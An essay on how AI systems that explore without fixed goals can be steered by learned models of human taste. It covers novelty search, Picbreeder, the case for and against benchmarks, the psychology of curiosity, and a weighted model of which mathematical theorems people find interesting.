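# Aligning AI exploration with human taste: how a learned sense of what is interesting can be built and tested

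## Why an exploring agent needs a judgement of interest

Open-ended exploration is a search with no final goal, in which a system keeps choosing new tasks or questions for itself. In most machine learning, by contrast, an engineer sets a problem and a program searches until it finds a solution or gets stuck. The usual model for open-ended search is biological evolution. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) compare evolution to a single program that has run for several billion years and still produces new designs, and they ask whether programmers could write something similar for architecture, music or algorithms. They reported that nobody had yet done so, and that even the more inventive evolutionary programs fairly quickly stopped finding anything new.

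The designer of an agent without a fixed goal has to give it some other reason to try one thing before another. Suppose a household robot can already find an apple, a knife and a potato on the kitchen counter, and nobody has told it what to do next. It could practise picking up the knife, slicing the potato, opening the fridge or finding the coffee machine. It could also practise moving a fork two centimetres to the left. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in a similar simulated kitchen. Each task is a list of states that the kitchen must pass through in order, such as knife in hand and then potato in slices. The list can be any length, so there are infinitely many tasks.

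### What a filter for learnable tasks lets through

If the robot picked tasks from that supply at random, it would mostly fail, because most of them are far beyond it. Researchers therefore began by filtering tasks for difficulty. The most important filter here is learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. The version that Zhang and colleagues use tests the agent on its tasks periodically and keeps two running averages of its success on each, one that follows the latest results and one that lags behind. A gap between the averages means that the agent's ability is changing, so the agent practises that task more. There is no gap for a mastered task or for a hopeless one, where the success rate stays at zero. A fall in success counts as much as a rise, so the agent also returns to skills it is losing.

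This works well against tasks that are too hard or too easy, but it does nothing about pointless ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that endlessly practises new arrangements of silverware, each learnable and slightly different from the last. Eight pieces of cutlery can lie in a row in 40,320 orders. At ten minutes of practice for each order, without a pause, the agent would need 280 days to get through them, and a ninth piece would make that nine times as long.

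This problem sometimes goes away on its own. After a few hundred arrangements, the robot may manage the rest at the first attempt, so the gap between the averages closes and the robot moves on to the potato. But skills carry over only in part, and any arrangement that still needs a little practice will show a rising success rate for as long as the practice lasts. That rise can be just as steep as the one for slicing a potato. More accurate measurement would not help, because the robot really is learning, even though nobody in the house would have chosen what it learns.

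The filter leaves out interestingness, the quality that makes something seem worth exploring to a particular judge at a particular time. A cook and a toddler will pick different tasks for the robot, and a cook who enjoyed the first table setting will not want to see the fortieth. A task can also be interesting in this sense without being amusing, since the owner of the house may find blocked drains very dull and still think them well worth an afternoon of the robot's time.

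Taste is a person's or group's stable pattern of judgements about what is interesting. A model of taste is any formula, trained model or prompted language model that scores things by how interesting people would find them. OMNI, for instance, combines learning progress with a language model that picks tasks people would find interesting.

### Cheap proofs and scarce attention

A much larger example comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026),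 so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

Reading proofs takes longer than generating them. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), counted more than a dozen problems on the list that he cares about a lot, and he expects checking and digesting the proofs to take months. Computers can do some of the checking. Leech and colleagues count 42% of the results as having a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a machine verify every step. No such program exists for deciding which of the 372 results a mathematician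 should read first, or which 4,000 problems OpenAI should try next. These choices become the bottleneck when an attempt costs a few hundred dollars but an expert needs weeks to understand the result.

Open-ended exploration would need a judgement of interest even more than this release did, because here the model worked on problems that people had already picked out as worth solving. Wilton calls open problems a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and adds that "the value they have is the value we have given them". Nicholas Williams, another contributor, points out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good. A system that posed its own conjectures would have no such stock of problems to draw on. It could easily produce true statements, such as correct sums of large numbers, and a proof checker would pass them all, however dull.

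Qualified people disagreed about the value of what OpenAI had posted. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of his own field, group theory, on the list, but noticed that some people were still calling the solved problems in their fields unimportant. The Association for Human Mathematics said in a statement, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had little patience with the statement. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) invites readers to imagine the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician whose work he championed, who had requested all those strange identities. AI models of taste were already helping to measure the importance of the release. One of the figures that Leech and colleagues give for it, 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, rests on a ranking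 by AI systems.

### Three claims about interest

Arguments of this sort easily go wrong because "X is interesting" can mean three different things. One of the problems that OpenAI's model solved was the Boone–Higman conjecture, an old question in group theory, the algebra of symmetry. Someone who calls the conjecture interesting might mean that it interests a particular person, such as Wilton, that it interests most qualified people, or that it deserves interest whether or not anyone is interested in it.

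The claim about Wilton is subjective, meaning its truth depends on one person's attitudes, but it can still be false. Wilton says he cares about the conjecture, so a model that predicted he was indifferent would be wrong. The claim about most qualified people is intersubjective, meaning its truth depends on attitudes across a group. A survey could test it, but someone would first have to decide who counts as qualified, and that decision can change the result. Aaronson makes this point about the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members, in his view, speak for themselves and not for mathematicians in general.

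The claim that the conjecture deserves interest is different, because people who make it usually mean that it is objectively true, regardless of who is judging. A survey cannot establish this, since a whole profession can be bored by what deserves interest or captivated by what doesn't. The claim needs reasons, and Aaronson offers one for the October results as a whole. He knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many further things with them, some of practical value. He may turn out to be wrong, but unlike a count of enthusiasts, his argument gives a reason to care about the results.

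It is hard to say whether any claim that something deserves interest is fully objective. Stanley and colleagues use bicycle gears to argue for doubt. Gears look like a real innovation only in a world with hills, and only to people who care about getting to the top of them. Whether there are hills is a plain fact, and a judge who forgot to check it would be making a mistake, but the second condition depends on the people. The claim that gears deserve interest could depend on the landscape and still be objective. Its dependence on what people want is a bigger threat to objectivity, and with household tasks it is difficult to see how to remove that dependence.

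Exploration is aligned with a chosen group of people when it goes where they would want it to go. A household robot, for example, is aligned with its household if it spends the afternoon on tasks the household would have picked after seeing the options. This definition is modest. It leaves open who should do the choosing, so the same robot could be well aligned with its manufacturer and badly aligned with the family that bought it. It also doesn't guarantee that the family's favourite tasks are worth exploring.

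### How builders put taste into numbers

The most direct way to find out what the family wants is a pairwise comparison. The builder shows someone two candidate tasks, say "slice the potato" and "swap the two forks", and asks which one the robot should try next. People tend to find this easier than scoring tasks out of ten, and it avoids the problem of different people using the scale differently.

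With enough such choices, the builder can train a preference model, which learns from human choices between pairs to predict which item people will prefer. It typically gives every task a score, and a larger difference between two scores means a more confident prediction. The model can also score tasks that nobody has compared, which is necessary because no family could compare an infinite supply of them. The method suits qualities that people find easier to recognise than to define. Zhang and colleagues compare an interesting task to a backflip, which is hard to capture in a formula but easy to recognise.

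An easier option is to replace the family's ratings with a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for interestingness. For the robot, that might be novelty, meaning how much a task differs from everything it has done before. For a mathematics paper, it might be the number of citations. Researchers usually test a proxy by reporting its correlation with human ratings. Correlation ranges from 1, when two sets of scores rise and fall together, through 0, when they show no such tendency, to −1, when one rises as the other falls. A decent correlation on ordinary tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the proxy may still fail on unusual ones. Novelty may match the family's ratings well across a week of cooking and cleaning, then give its top score to putting the cutlery in the toaster. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, applies when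 an agent goes looking for such cases.

### The validation dilemma

To prove that the robot's model of taste works, its builder might turn to an objective benchmark, a fixed test whose right answers do not depend on who is judging. Such a test is simple for slicing a potato, because the potato is either in slices or it is not. But a test of interest needs labels that mark some tasks as more interesting than others, and someone has to supply those labels.

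Suppose thirty adults choose the more interesting task in each of a thousand pairs by majority vote, and the model picks the same task in 900 of them. Another laboratory with the same labels could reproduce this result, but it shows only that the model agrees with those thirty adults. If the builder had hired thirty professional cooks instead, many labels would have been different, and the same model could have matched only 700. Agreement among the thirty adults does not by itself show that they are right, because it may come from a shared upbringing or training.

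The alternative to using judges is a numerical measure. Researchers in artificial life have tried this with the simulated worlds they build in the hope of producing open-ended evolution. Stanley and colleagues recount how Mark Bedau introduced the "activity statistics" in 1992, a set of measurements of how open-ended such a world is. Alastair Channon's world, Geb, met the test's highest standard. Yet anyone who watched these worlds could see that they fell far short of nature. The creatures learned to chase one another or grow faster, but little else exciting happened. Researchers then began to debate whether the test had missed the real issue.

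So when the count conflicted with onlookers' judgement, researchers doubted the count. One episode does not prove that every such measure must fail, and somebody may yet devise a statistic that scores Geb low and the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution that produced most major animal groups, high. But people would trust that statistic because it matched what informed people already found impressive, so the test would still depend on human judgement.

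When a model of interest is tested against human labels, a high score shows only that it agrees with the people who supplied them. Testing it against a countable quantity shows only that it tracks the quantity, and somebody still had to judge that the quantity stands for interest. Stanley and colleagues remark that scientists often seem allergic to subjectivity, and suggest partly giving up the search for a foolproof objective measure. They note that AI has advanced without any agreed measure of intelligence, and they think researchers can formalise subjective notions such as impressiveness without losing rigour.

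Even if the model agrees with these people, it takes a further argument to show that the model is right. One possible argument is that these particular people are good judges, an idea that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Another is that following their taste leads to results that are valuable on other grounds. After a month of choosing tasks the way the family would, the robot can cook dinner, whereas after a month of following learning progress alone, it can lay forks in 4,320 different orders. This comparison is persuasive because everyone in the house already thinks that dinner matters more.

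## Deciding whether to demand an objective benchmark

Everyone in the house may agree that dinner matters more than forks, but an engineer who wants to publish the result will still be asked, reasonably, for a test score. Suppose two laboratories build household robots that set their own tasks, and each claims that its robot explores in the more interesting way. If they offer only videos, readers will tend to believe the more famous laboratory or the one with the better video. If both robots instead spend a month in identical kitchens and then attempt the same fifty recipes, which neither team has seen, anyone can compare the results, and even an unknown student can show that their robot does better than a rich company's.

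A fixed test also protects builders from their own selective memory and reporting. Someone who has watched a robot for a month will remember the afternoon it discovered the whisk better than the twenty afternoons it spent in the cutlery drawer. A team with forty trial runs can easily show visitors the best one without meaning to mislead them. Fixing the number of runs and the pass mark in advance removes most of that freedom to choose. Other teams can then repeat the work to find out whether the result holds. They can also detect improvements too small for an onlooker to notice, such as a rise in the success rate from 60% to 63%, and gains of that size can add up to substantial progress in a field.

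Benchmarks also help guard against favouritism. A committee that funds whatever it finds interesting may well end up funding its friends, and rejected applicants have no published rules to appeal to. Benchmarks can be unfair too, but everyone can read the rules and object to them. Anyone who wants to drop benchmarks has to explain what will do these jobs instead.

### Why closeness to a goal can mislead

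Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist and co-author of the bicycle-gear example, thinks the habit of measuring progress does real damage when the goal is ambitious. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130*, he points out that "objective" can be a noun, meaning a goal people work towards, or an adjective, describing something anyone can observe and measure. His argument is mainly about goals.

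The argument against objectives starts from the premise that ambitious goals are deceptive, in the sense that a search can get closer to the goal by the obvious measure while heading for a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the tube, and the way out is to push them together. Stanley regards deception as close to the definition of a hard problem, since a problem would be easy if every improvement led towards the solution.

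Stanley's next premise is that stepping stones, the intermediate discoveries that make a later one possible, rarely resemble what they lead to. Vacuum tubes led to early computers, but nobody who set out to build a computer from nothing would think of starting with vacuum tubes. He imagines someone gathering the cleverest people of 5,000 years ago and ordering them to build a computer. They would fail, because nobody had discovered electricity, and they would also miss whatever they might have found by following their own curiosity. Stanley and Lehman point out in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that jazz and blues similarly led to rock and roll without anyone having aimed at it.

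If both premises hold, selecting by closeness to the goal will discard the discoveries the search needs. Measuring closeness more accurately would make this worse, because the vacuum tube would get a low score even more reliably. The search therefore needs a different criterion for what to keep. Stanley proposes people's sense of what is interesting, and he thinks experts judge this well even when they cannot justify their judgments.

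Stanley limits the argument to distant goals. He thinks it is sensible to aim for lunch, or for the next version of a piece of software. He also admits that a search without a goal is risky and may never solve the problem someone needed solved. These concessions make the argument more believable but harder to test, since a defender can say that any goal somebody reached directly must have been close. OpenAI's model solved open problems that people had set it, but Stanley could reply that generations of mathematicians had already supplied the stepping stones. Yet nobody could tell in advance which of the problems were one step away, so a builder has no ready way to check whether a goal is near enough to aim for.

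### The maze experiments

Examples from history cannot show how often closeness to a goal misleads a search. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* cites natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art as great sources of discovery that have no unified goal, but nobody can rerun them with one and compare the results. Researchers can make that comparison in a computer maze by running searches with and without a goal.

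Lehman and Stanley put a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends near the exit. A small neural network steered the robot, using range sensors and a crude compass that pointed to the exit. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced these networks by repeatedly scoring them and making altered copies of the high scorers. The networks could grow more complex over time. In the goal-directed version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. In novelty search, a robot scored higher the farther it finished from where others had, regardless of its distance from the exit. All other settings were identical.

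The novelty of a behaviour x is its mean distance to the k most similar behaviours so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of x, which the program draws from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. The researcher chooses k and dist. In the maze, a behaviour is the spot where the robot stops, and dist is the squared straight-line distance between two spots. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, while one that stops 10, 10 and 20 units away scores 200. The second robot is more likely to have offspring, even if it has moved away from the exit.

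Lehman and Stanley counted a run as solved when a robot stopped within five units of the exit. They also ran a control in which the algorithm chose parents at random.

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

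On the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search tried an average of 18,274 robots, while goal-directed search tried 56,334. On the hard maze, where robots have to score worse on closeness before they can reach the exit, rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing parents at random.

Lehman and Stanley designed that maze to be deceptive, so the result shows that closeness to the goal can be a useless guide, but not how often it is. In their second experiment, they taught a simulated two-legged robot to walk, a task other researchers already considered difficult. Over 50 runs of each method, robots from novelty search covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots bred for distance. Even so, Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better.

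The maze with missing walls matters most to a builder who needs a model of taste. The robot could wander into empty space, where there was always a new spot to stop, and novelty search almost always failed, as in the cutlery problem. In the closed maze, the walls had substituted for a judgement of interest, because robots soon ran out of new places to stop except further along the corridors. In the interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Stanley calls novelty only a proxy for interestingness, since almost everything interesting is novel but plenty of novel things are dull.

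The designer's judgement also enters through dist. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots in quite different parts of the maze could count as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. When they recorded the robot's position 200 times during the run, it did about as well as when they recorded only the final position. The description had to preserve the useful differences between robots, and they had no formula for identifying those differences.

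### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, used people's choices in place of a formula. Visitors picked the pictures they liked from a computer-generated set, and the program bred a new set from those, again with NEAT (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). Visitors could publish a picture, and anyone else could continue breeding from it. The site as a whole had no goal, though some visitors had their own. By August 2010 it held more than 7,500 published pictures, produced through more than 155,000 selections, and 88.1% of the published pictures branched from another picture.

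These choices led to recognisable faces, animals and landscapes, and to the Skull, which became one of the site's best-known pictures. It took 74 generations, and its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The people who picked those ancestors liked them for their own sake.

Ratings on the site allow a rough test of whether popular taste picks out stepping stones. The 763 top-rated pictures had on average 0.37 top-rated children each, against 0.09 for pictures in general. Secretan and colleagues take this as a reason to promote promising pictures. But the site displayed top-rated pictures on its front page, and about four times as many people bred from them as from the average picture, which could account for the whole difference. The figures also imply that only about 280 of the 763 had a top-rated parent, so keeping only the most popular pictures would have cut off the ancestors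 of most of the site's later successes.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tested whether the same algorithm could reproduce pictures it had already produced. They chose six from Picbreeder and replaced the visitors' choices with a score for pixel-by-pixel similarity to the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures each. The algorithm reached the simplest target in 14 runs, a crescent in 11 and an eye in one. It never reached the other three, which included a butterfly and the Skull. Each run at the Skull went through 4.5 million pictures, whereas Picbreeder's visitors had reached it in 74 generations of 15 pictures, about 1,100 in all.

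This comparison is not quite fair to goal-directed search, because nobody on Picbreeder had set out to breed the Skull. It became a target only after it turned up, and Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed again from scratch. The experiment shows that pursuing a goal by resemblance can fail badly, but not that wandering is a good way to reach a goal chosen beforehand. They reply that producing a particular picture may be the wrong measure of success, because Picbreeder's real achievement is that it keeps producing interesting pictures of many kinds. That seems right, but using this measure still requires someone to judge whether the pictures are interesting.

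### Researchers' own hunches

*Art In The Sciences Of The Artificial* (Stanley, 2018) argues that AI and artificial life have a relationship to art that much of science lacks. In Stanley's view, algorithms in these fields depict or interpret nature, as paintings often do, so a researcher can feel that an algorithm resonates with nature. He describes cases from his own career in which such an impression led him to new algorithms and new encodings, the schemes by which a program represents a design. He complains that the fields largely ignore these impressions, and he thinks progress may suffer if scientists cannot discuss them openly.

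Cases from one successful career cannot show that such impressions are reliable, because they leave out other people's hunches that led nowhere. But Stanley only wants to allow some subjectivity into the discussion, and the resulting ideas can still be tested. Even a strict believer in benchmarks has a reason to agree. If a researcher picked an algorithm because it seemed lifelike, but the published paper reports only test scores, colleagues can't question the judgement that shaped the project.

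### Steering a search and scoring it afterwards

Stanley's own evidence depends on objective measurement. The claim that novelty search beat goal-directed search rests on counting the robots that stopped within five units of an exit over a fixed number of runs, with a random control. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze result in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. Mouret found that novelty alone produced solutions fastest, while combining novelty with closeness to the exit produced more exact ones. Without such measurements, readers would have to take the inventors' word that novelty search seemed more creative.

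Novelty search checked whether each robot had reached the exit, because the program had to know when to stop. This did no harm, since the check didn't affect which robots had offspring. Stanley's premises are a reason not to reward closeness to a goal during the search, but a score computed afterward can't lead the search into a dead end.

A benchmark can still mislead later research, though, because research is itself a search. If conferences accept only algorithms that beat last year's score, the benchmark steers the field just as distance to the exit steered the robots, and researchers may abandon a promising approach that scores badly at first. Woolley and Stanley raise a similar objection. Anyone who judged NEAT by its ability to produce a skull on demand would reject it, even though it produced the Skull. They suggest judging such algorithms by the diversity of their discoveries.

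This is a good reason not to require all work in a field to meet a single benchmark, but a weaker reason to rely on reviewers' taste, since fashions also lead fields into dead ends. Picbreeder avoided this partly because hundreds of people with different tastes were choosing, and partly because the site kept every published picture, however unpopular.

### Whether open-endedness itself can have a score

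Open-ended exploration has no fixed endpoint like the exit of a maze, so a benchmark for it would have to measure open-endedness directly. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that this is "both possible and important". They call a system open-ended for a given observer if its products keep surprising that observer but become easier to predict as the observer sees more of them. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (For the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, also supports precise definitions of complexity and diversity, but insists that open-endedness is worth studying in its own right.

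Hughes and colleagues name Stepney and Hickinbotham (2023) as holding the opposite view. The best argument for it is that a truly open-ended system will eventually do something that a measure's description of the system doesn't cover. A novelty score based on where a maze robot stops would miss a robot that learned to draw on the walls. Somebody would have to notice the drawings and write a new measure. The definition from Hughes and colleagues faces this objection because the observer has to decide which prediction errors count before knowing anything about the system. They have a good reason for that rule, which is to stop the observer from rigging the answer, but it also prevents anyone from adjusting the measure when the drawings appear.

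The objection does not rule out a weaker kind of measurement, one that can disqualify a system without certifying those that pass. Stanley and colleagues recall that Emily Dolson, Anya Vostinar and Charles Ofria tried in 2015 to identify what open-ended evolution is not. A test of this sort can disqualify, for example, a system that has repeated itself for a month. Bedau's activity statistics might have caused less trouble if people had read them this way and concluded only that Geb had not failed yet.

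### Where to ask for a benchmark

A workable rule is to demand a benchmark for any part of the system whose success the team can define before the search begins, but to use the score to guide the search only when the goal is a step or so away. Slicing a potato meets both conditions if the robot can already hold a knife. The team can also benchmark the exploration method by testing two ways of choosing tasks, plus random choice as a control, in the same kitchen for the same number of hours, and then counting the recipes the robot can complete. Those recipes should play no part in choosing the robot's tasks, and the team should replace them once it starts using the score to choose designs.

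The team can measure how well a model of taste predicts the choices of a named group of people. This test has construct validity only if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which here is interestingness.

No benchmark can show which unfamiliar task to spend the next hour on when nobody knows where it will lead, or whether a month of exploration was worthwhile overall. For these judgments, the builder should ask several people with different tastes, record their choices and reasons before anyone knows the results, and keep the rejected tasks so that someone else can return to them. These records can partly substitute for a benchmark because outsiders can check them for hindsight and favouritism, which they cannot do with a video.

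## Finding out how far people agree

A builder who asks several people what the robot should try next will often get different answers, and a tally of the votes won't show why. The people may have different tastes, in which case the builder needs separate models. They may share a taste but know different things, so that a task one of them mastered years ago is new to another. The builder then needs a record of what each person already knows. Or they may hardly care and have picked at random, in which case the builder needs more votes.

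### New, but within reach

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who began publishing on the subject in 1949, traced interest mainly to novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict, according to *Commonly Interesting Images* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2024). He thought that these qualities excite a viewer and that people most enjoy moderate excitement. On this view, enjoyment rises and then falls as complexity increases, forming an upside-down U, with a blank wall too plain to enjoy and a screen full of static too busy.

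Marin, Lampatz and colleagues write in *Berlyne Revisited* that converging evidence for this curve is still missing, and suggest that researchers have treated complexity as one quality when it is several. The result also depends on what people are asked. Berlyne found in 1963 that people rated complex things as more interesting but less pleasing than simple ones. A builder who asks visitors which task they would enjoy watching could therefore get roughly the reverse of their ranking for interest.

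In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in their knowledge. He wanted to explain why curiosity can be intense, why it passes quickly, and why satisfying it tends to disappoint. On this account, people need some knowledge of a subject before they can be curious about it. An algebraist could feel the lack of a proof of the Boone–Higman conjecture for years, while someone who has never heard of group theory would feel nothing, even though their gap is much larger.

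*Interest and Confusion Contrasting Theoretical Approaches* sets out the view of another psychologist, Paul Silvia, that interest results from two quick judgements. One is whether a thing is new or complex. The other is whether the person feels able to make sense of it, which Silvia calls coping potential. People are interested when both answers are yes. When something is new but they feel unable to make sense of it, they are confused, which signals them to change strategy, try harder or give up.

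People can disagree about whether something is interesting while applying the same rule, such as "new, yet I can cope with it". Under that rule, the proof that the square root of two is not a fraction would not interest a professor who has known it for decades, or a seven-year-old who cannot follow it. A fifteen-year-old who has just learned what a proof by contradiction is may find it wonderful. A survey of the three would record one vote for the proof and two against, although the two against would have opposite reasons. If a builder responded by looking for an easier theorem, it would please the child but bore the professor more.

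### Labels that expire

Infants can't answer surveys, so Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, took looking away as a sign that 7- and 8-month-olds had lost interest. In their first experiment, each infant watched up to 42 animated scenes in which a patterned screen rose and fell in front of a familiar object, such as a toy fire truck. The object was always there the first time. After that, it appeared with a fixed probability, which was set for each scene between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.05. The scene continued until the infant looked away for more than a second.

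The researchers then needed to measure how predictable each event was to someone who had seen only the earlier ones. They used a simple statistical learner that assigns a probability p to each possible next event and updates these probabilities after every reveal. The complexity of an event is −log₂ p, in bits, so an event with a probability of one half has a complexity of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. Suppose the fire truck has appeared ten times out of ten, and the learner started by counting one imaginary case of each outcome. The probability of another appearance is then 11/12, which gives a complexity of 0.13 bits for seeing the truck again and 3.6 bits for an empty space.

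Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away at around 1.25 bits, or a probability of about 42%. The effect was small. In the analysis that controlled for other influences, an event two standard deviations from average complexity raised the rate of looking away by about 23%, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The effect had the same shape but was stronger in a second experiment, in which an object popped out of one of three boxes at a time.

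In these scenes, a ball can go from surprising to tedious in under a minute without changing. Interest also changes over longer periods, as people age. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* cites several studies in which the highest level of complexity that infants prefer rises as they get older. The paper itself found that only the older infants' looking time depended on the number of edges in a scene. Experience has a similar effect, according to *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience*, which discusses the idea that learners prefer sources offering slightly more than they already know.

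Adults' interests develop over longer periods. Hidi and Renninger (2006), in *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development*, distinguish triggered situational interest, maintained situational interest, emerging individual interest and well-developed individual interest. Someone might smell fresh bread at a neighbour's house, then bake every Saturday because the neighbour does, then start reading about yeast on their own, and years later keep a notebook of experiments with rye. OISE's *Exploring interest in education* explains that knowledge and a sense of the subject's value grow along with the interest. In a 2026 article with the same main title, Hidi and Renninger describe interest as malleable and its fluctuations as normal. The 2006 model gives no duration for any phase, so a builder can't use it to work out when to ask people again.

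Expertise raises the amount of complexity a person can take, but it may also lead them to prefer the plainer of two objects, for reasons a beginner can't see. Abdullahu and Grabner give the example of Kazimir Malevich's *Black Square*, which anyone could draw and which people had surely drawn before 1915. It interested viewers who knew what painting had been until then and could see how Malevich was changing it.

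A label such as "poaching an egg is more interesting than making soup" goes out of date as the judge gains experience. A cook who gave that label in January may have poached two hundred eggs by June. The builder should store each label with its date and a note of what the judge could already do, and should show the same people a sample of old pairs again to see how many answers have changed. This is more urgent with an exploring agent, because people learn from what it shows them. After a month of watching the robot invent omelettes, the family will know more about eggs than they did when they supplied the labels.

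Some preferences should last longer than the choices they produce. A cook may always prefer tasks that teach a technique over tasks that repeat one, even though the tasks that qualify change every month. To find out how far people share a taste, a researcher has to compare these lasting preferences.

### A shared centre and a deviation

Silvère Gangloff has tried to do this for mathematics. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) uses the word evaluator for any person or group that singles out some theorems from the rest. Each theorem x has a list of measurable features φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on, and evaluator c gives each feature a weight. The interest of the theorem for that evaluator is the weighted sum:

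I_c(x) = w_c1 × φ₁(x) + w_c2 × φ₂(x) + …

Only the order of the scores matters, so Gangloff rescales each evaluator's weights to the same overall length. The average of these rescaled weights is the shared centre, w₀, and each evaluator's deviation from it is δ_c = w_c − w₀. Suppose two evaluators score theorems on two features, the novelty of the theorem and the length of its proof relative to its statement. If their weights are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the centre is (0.7, 0.7) and the deviations are (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1).

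Any set of evaluators has an average, including people who have nothing in common, so Gangloff measures how much each evaluator loses by using the centre in place of its own weights. This requires a way of grading a ranking. He uses AUROC, which is the probability that the weights rank a theorem the evaluator singled out above one it did not. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. The share of the centre is

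s_c = (AUROC with the shared weights − 0.5) ÷ (AUROC with the evaluator's own weights − 0.5)

so a share of 100% means that the evaluator loses nothing, and a share of zero means that the shared weights do no better than a coin.

The main data come from Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics in Lean, with 237,115 hand-written theorems. Gangloff treats three practices as evaluations of theorems. Contributors mark the main results of each file in its documentation (3,205 theorems). Curators maintain four lists, one of which tracks 100 famous theorems. The wider community has given names to 1,684 results, such as Fermat's little theorem. The 15 features are all "ex ante", meaning that a program can compute them as soon as the theorem has been proved. They include the size of the statement, the length of the longest chain of earlier results that the proof depends on, the spread of subfields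 it draws on, and how surprising a language model finds the statement. Gangloff converts each feature into a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so that a theorem doesn't score higher just because proofs in its subfield are long. He tests the weights on files that he didn't use to fit them.

| How people singled out the theorem | AUROC, own weights | AUROC, shared weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
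| Marked as a main result | 0.783 | 0.758 | 91% |
| Put on a curated list | 0.833 | 0.829 | 99% |
| Given a name | 0.830 | 0.822 | 98% |

For the marked results, the calculation is (0.758 − 0.5) ÷ (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.258 ÷ 0.283 = 0.91. The shared weights favour new theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements and rest on a deep chain of results from several subfields. No single feature does as well as the whole set. The best one for the marked results, the length of that chain, scores 0.725. Counting how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the prediction. This is good news for an exploring agent, which has to judge its results before anyone has used them.

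The 91% compares the shared weights only with the ranking given by the contributors' own weights. That ranking itself puts the wrong theorem first in about 22% of pairs, so the 91% doesn't measure how often the shared weights are right. Despite the high figure, the groups rarely pick the same theorems. Of the theorems that at least one of two groups singled out, both singled out only 3% to 10%.

The centre also has a built-in advantage, since each group's own weights make up a third of it. Gangloff provides the figures for a stricter test, which uses one group's weights to rank theorems for another. The weights fitted to named theorems score 0.706 on the marked results, so their margin over a coin flip is 73% of the margin that the contributors' own weights achieve. Across all six pairings, this percentage ranges from 73% to 95%. The groups still agree a lot, but the contributors look more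 distinctive at 73% than at 91%.

### Subfields, authors and other libraries

Separate weights for each subject have not noticeably improved predictions, although many mathematicians would expect the deviations to follow subject lines. An algebraist, for example, might value a classification most, and a probabilist a sharp estimate. When Gangloff gave each subfield of Mathlib its own weights, they predicted slightly worse than the pooled weights, by 0.010 to 0.026. On a sample of 20,144 research papers from 2010 to 2018, separate weights for about 30 categories made practically no difference.

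Part of the reason is that a subfield has fewer theorems to learn from, so its weights are noisier. The features also don't distinguish a classification from an estimate. So the experiment shows that subfields don't differ noticeably in how they weight proof depth or novelty, but it can't show whether mathematicians in different subfields prefer different kinds of theorem.

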